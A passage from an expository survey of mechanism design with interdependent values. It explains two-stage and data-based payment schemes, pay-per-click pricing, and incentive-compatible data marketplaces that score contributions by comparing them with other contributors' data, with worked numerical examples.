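When the mechanism decides whether bidder i wins, it cannot use i's signal to work out how much the others value the good, because i could lower that signal and report a more generous value function to compensate. The mechanism therefore cannot compare bidders directly, and single crossing alone guarantees nothing better than choosing one of the n bidders at random. If signals have diminishing returns, a mechanism can achieve an approximation ratio that grows with (log n)². Eden, Feldman and colleagues reduced the ratio to 5 in a 2024 paper. If each bidder's value depends on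 at most k other signals, a ratio of 2(k + 1) is possible without assuming diminishing returns.

### Payments that use what happens afterwards

The seller of the painting cannot check bidder 1's claim about its quality before the sale, but the buyer may discover the quality later. In 2004 Claudio Mezzetti proposed a two-stage mechanism that uses such later information. Agents first report their types, and the mechanism chooses the allocation. They then observe and report their own payoffs, and each receives the sum of the payoffs that the others report.

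If bidder 1's taste is 20 and the quality is 60, an honest report gives the painting to bidder 2, who values it at 100. Bidder 1 then receives 100. If she lied to win the painting, she would get something worth only 80 to her. If her taste is 60 and the quality is 20, she gets 80 by winning and would get 60 by losing. In both cases she wants the painting to go to the person who values it more. The seller can recover some of the money by adding a charge that depends only on the other bidder's report.

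This mechanism requires people to know their own payoffs in time for the seller to use them. It also gives them no positive reason to report those payoffs truthfully, since a second-stage report affects only what others receive. In their 2005 survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu called the mechanism fragile because people's perceptions of their own payoffs may be noisy and subjective.

#### Charging for bias and paying for accuracy

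Bergemann and colleagues replace the second round of reports with data. After choosing the allocation, the designer observes an estimate of the unknown fact that matters to everyone and uses it to set the payments. For example, on an advertising platform, the estimate might come from users' clicks.

In the main example, two agents share a numerical decision y. Agent i has a private signal about an unknown state ω and a private bias θ_i, and suffers a loss of (y − θ_i − ω)². The efficient decision is the average of the two biases plus the best estimate of ω from both signals.

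No payments based on reports alone can support this decision. Suppose agent 2's bias is 0, and compare two types of agent 1. One has a bias of 0 and a signal that puts the estimate of ω at 0. The other has a bias of 2 and a signal that puts the estimate at 1.

To prevent lies about the bias, a payment rule must charge (2 − 0)²/4 = 1 for raising the reported bias from 0 to 2, whatever the signal. To prevent lies about the signal, it must charge the difference between the biases for raising the estimate by 1, which is 0 if agent 1's bias is 0 and 2 if it is 2. If we change the bias first and then the signal, the second type must therefore pay 1 + 2 = 3 more than the first. If we change the signal first, it must pay only 0 + 1 = 1 more. No payment rule can satisfy both requirements, so none prevents both kinds of lie.

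If the designer later observes ω, it can charge each agent for the effect on the other agent's actual loss. Agent i then pays on average

(θ_i − θ_j)²/4 − (the change in the estimate due to i's signal)².

The agent pays for pulling the decision towards its own bias and earns money for making the estimate more accurate. In the example, the second type of agent 1 would pay 1 for its bias. If the estimate based on agent 2's signal alone were 0, agent 1 would also receive 1 for its information.

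Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer needs only an unbiased estimate of the state if payoffs are linear in the state. Such an estimate is also enough in the quadratic example, because its noise adds the same amount to an agent's measured loss whatever the decision. For more general payoffs, the most an agent can gain by lying shrinks to zero as the estimate improves with more data.

Pay-per-click advertising already works partly in this way. If every advertisement would get the same click rate, charging the winner the second-highest value per click gives advertisers no reason to lie about their values or what they know about the click rate. This fails if click rates differ. Suppose advertiser 1 values a click at $5 and would get 2 clicks per 100 displays, while advertiser 2 values a click at $4 and would get 5. Advertiser 2 should win, since 100 displays are worth $20 to it and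 only $10 to advertiser 1. But advertiser 1 can exaggerate its click rate, win, and pay $4 for each of its 2 clicks, for a profit of $2. It should instead pay $20, the value of the 100 displays to advertiser 2, but the platform can estimate that price only if it knows advertiser 2's click rate from other auctions.

The result also no longer holds if one agent's bias directly affects another's payoff, because the payment then depends again on a report that nobody can check.

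### Data that nobody can verify

Fallah and colleagues assumed that the platform could verify users' data. Many data marketplaces can't, and they may never learn the true answer either. If a platform pays by the number of observations, contributors can generate fake ones, so it has to judge each contributor's data against somebody else's.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025) design such a comparison for normally distributed data with known variance σ² and unknown mean. A broker asks the cheapest contributor to collect all but one observation and the second-cheapest to collect the last one. Each contributor's payment decreases as the squared difference between the averages of the two submissions grows.

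The size of this penalty determines how much data a contributor collects. Suppose the broker wants 100 observations from the cheapest contributor, at a cost of 1 each, and sets the penalty at 100²/σ² times the squared difference. If the contributor collects n observations, random error in their average adds 10,000/n to the expected penalty. The collection cost and this part of the penalty total n + 10,000/n, which reaches its minimum of 200 at n = 100. Collecting only 50 observations and inventing the rest would raise the total to 250.

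If the other contributor is honest, collecting and reporting data honestly is therefore a best response. Payments to contributors always add up to what buyers pay. The only welfare loss comes from asking the second-cheapest contributor to collect one observation, and Chen and colleagues prove that no mechanism has a truthful equilibrium with a smaller loss. They also prove that no mechanism can make honest collection a dominant strategy, because if nobody else collects data, a contributor can invent it for free without being caught.

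The payments have some of the same weaknesses as Cremer and McLean's bets. In the example, the single comparison observation is so noisy that the cheapest contributor's payment has a standard deviation of about 14,000, for work that costs 100. The broker offsets the average penalty with a fixed refund of 10,100. If both contributors submitted the same invented number, the penalty would disappear and the cheapest contributor would keep the refund. Submitting the same invented number is also an equilibrium, although the two would have to agree on it.

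*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of normal data. Its method resembles a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Suppose the data are people's heights. To score an agent, the mechanism draws one height from the other agents' data, say 175 cm, and calculates the share of their remaining data at or below that height. It then predicts this share from the agent's submission. If the true share is 0.60 and the prediction is 0.55, the agent's penalty is the squared difference, 0.0025.

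If everyone knows the prior over possible distributions, the mechanism can make the best possible prediction from genuine data. A false submission can only make the prediction worse, so honest reporting is an exact equilibrium. An agent also strictly lowers its expected penalty by submitting more genuine data, as long as further data is still informative.

A simpler version needs no prior. It pools the agent's submission with some of the other agents' data and predicts from the pool, which makes honest reporting an approximate equilibrium. With 1,000 observations in the pool and 1,000 in the comparison set, lying can reduce the expected penalty by at most 0.0005, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clinton and colleagues apply this version to text and images by converting them to numerical features.

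In one experiment, an agent with 500 real questions about encyclopedia-style articles added 500 that a small language model had written. Its average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. A simple comparison of averages also detected the fake questions, but in a simulation with yes-or-no data, the same method rewarded an agent for adding fake answers.

Chen and colleagues assume that the broker knows each contributor's cost of collecting data, so the payments do not have to include any rent for private costs. They leave open the case where contributors can misreport both their costs and their data, which they defer to later work.
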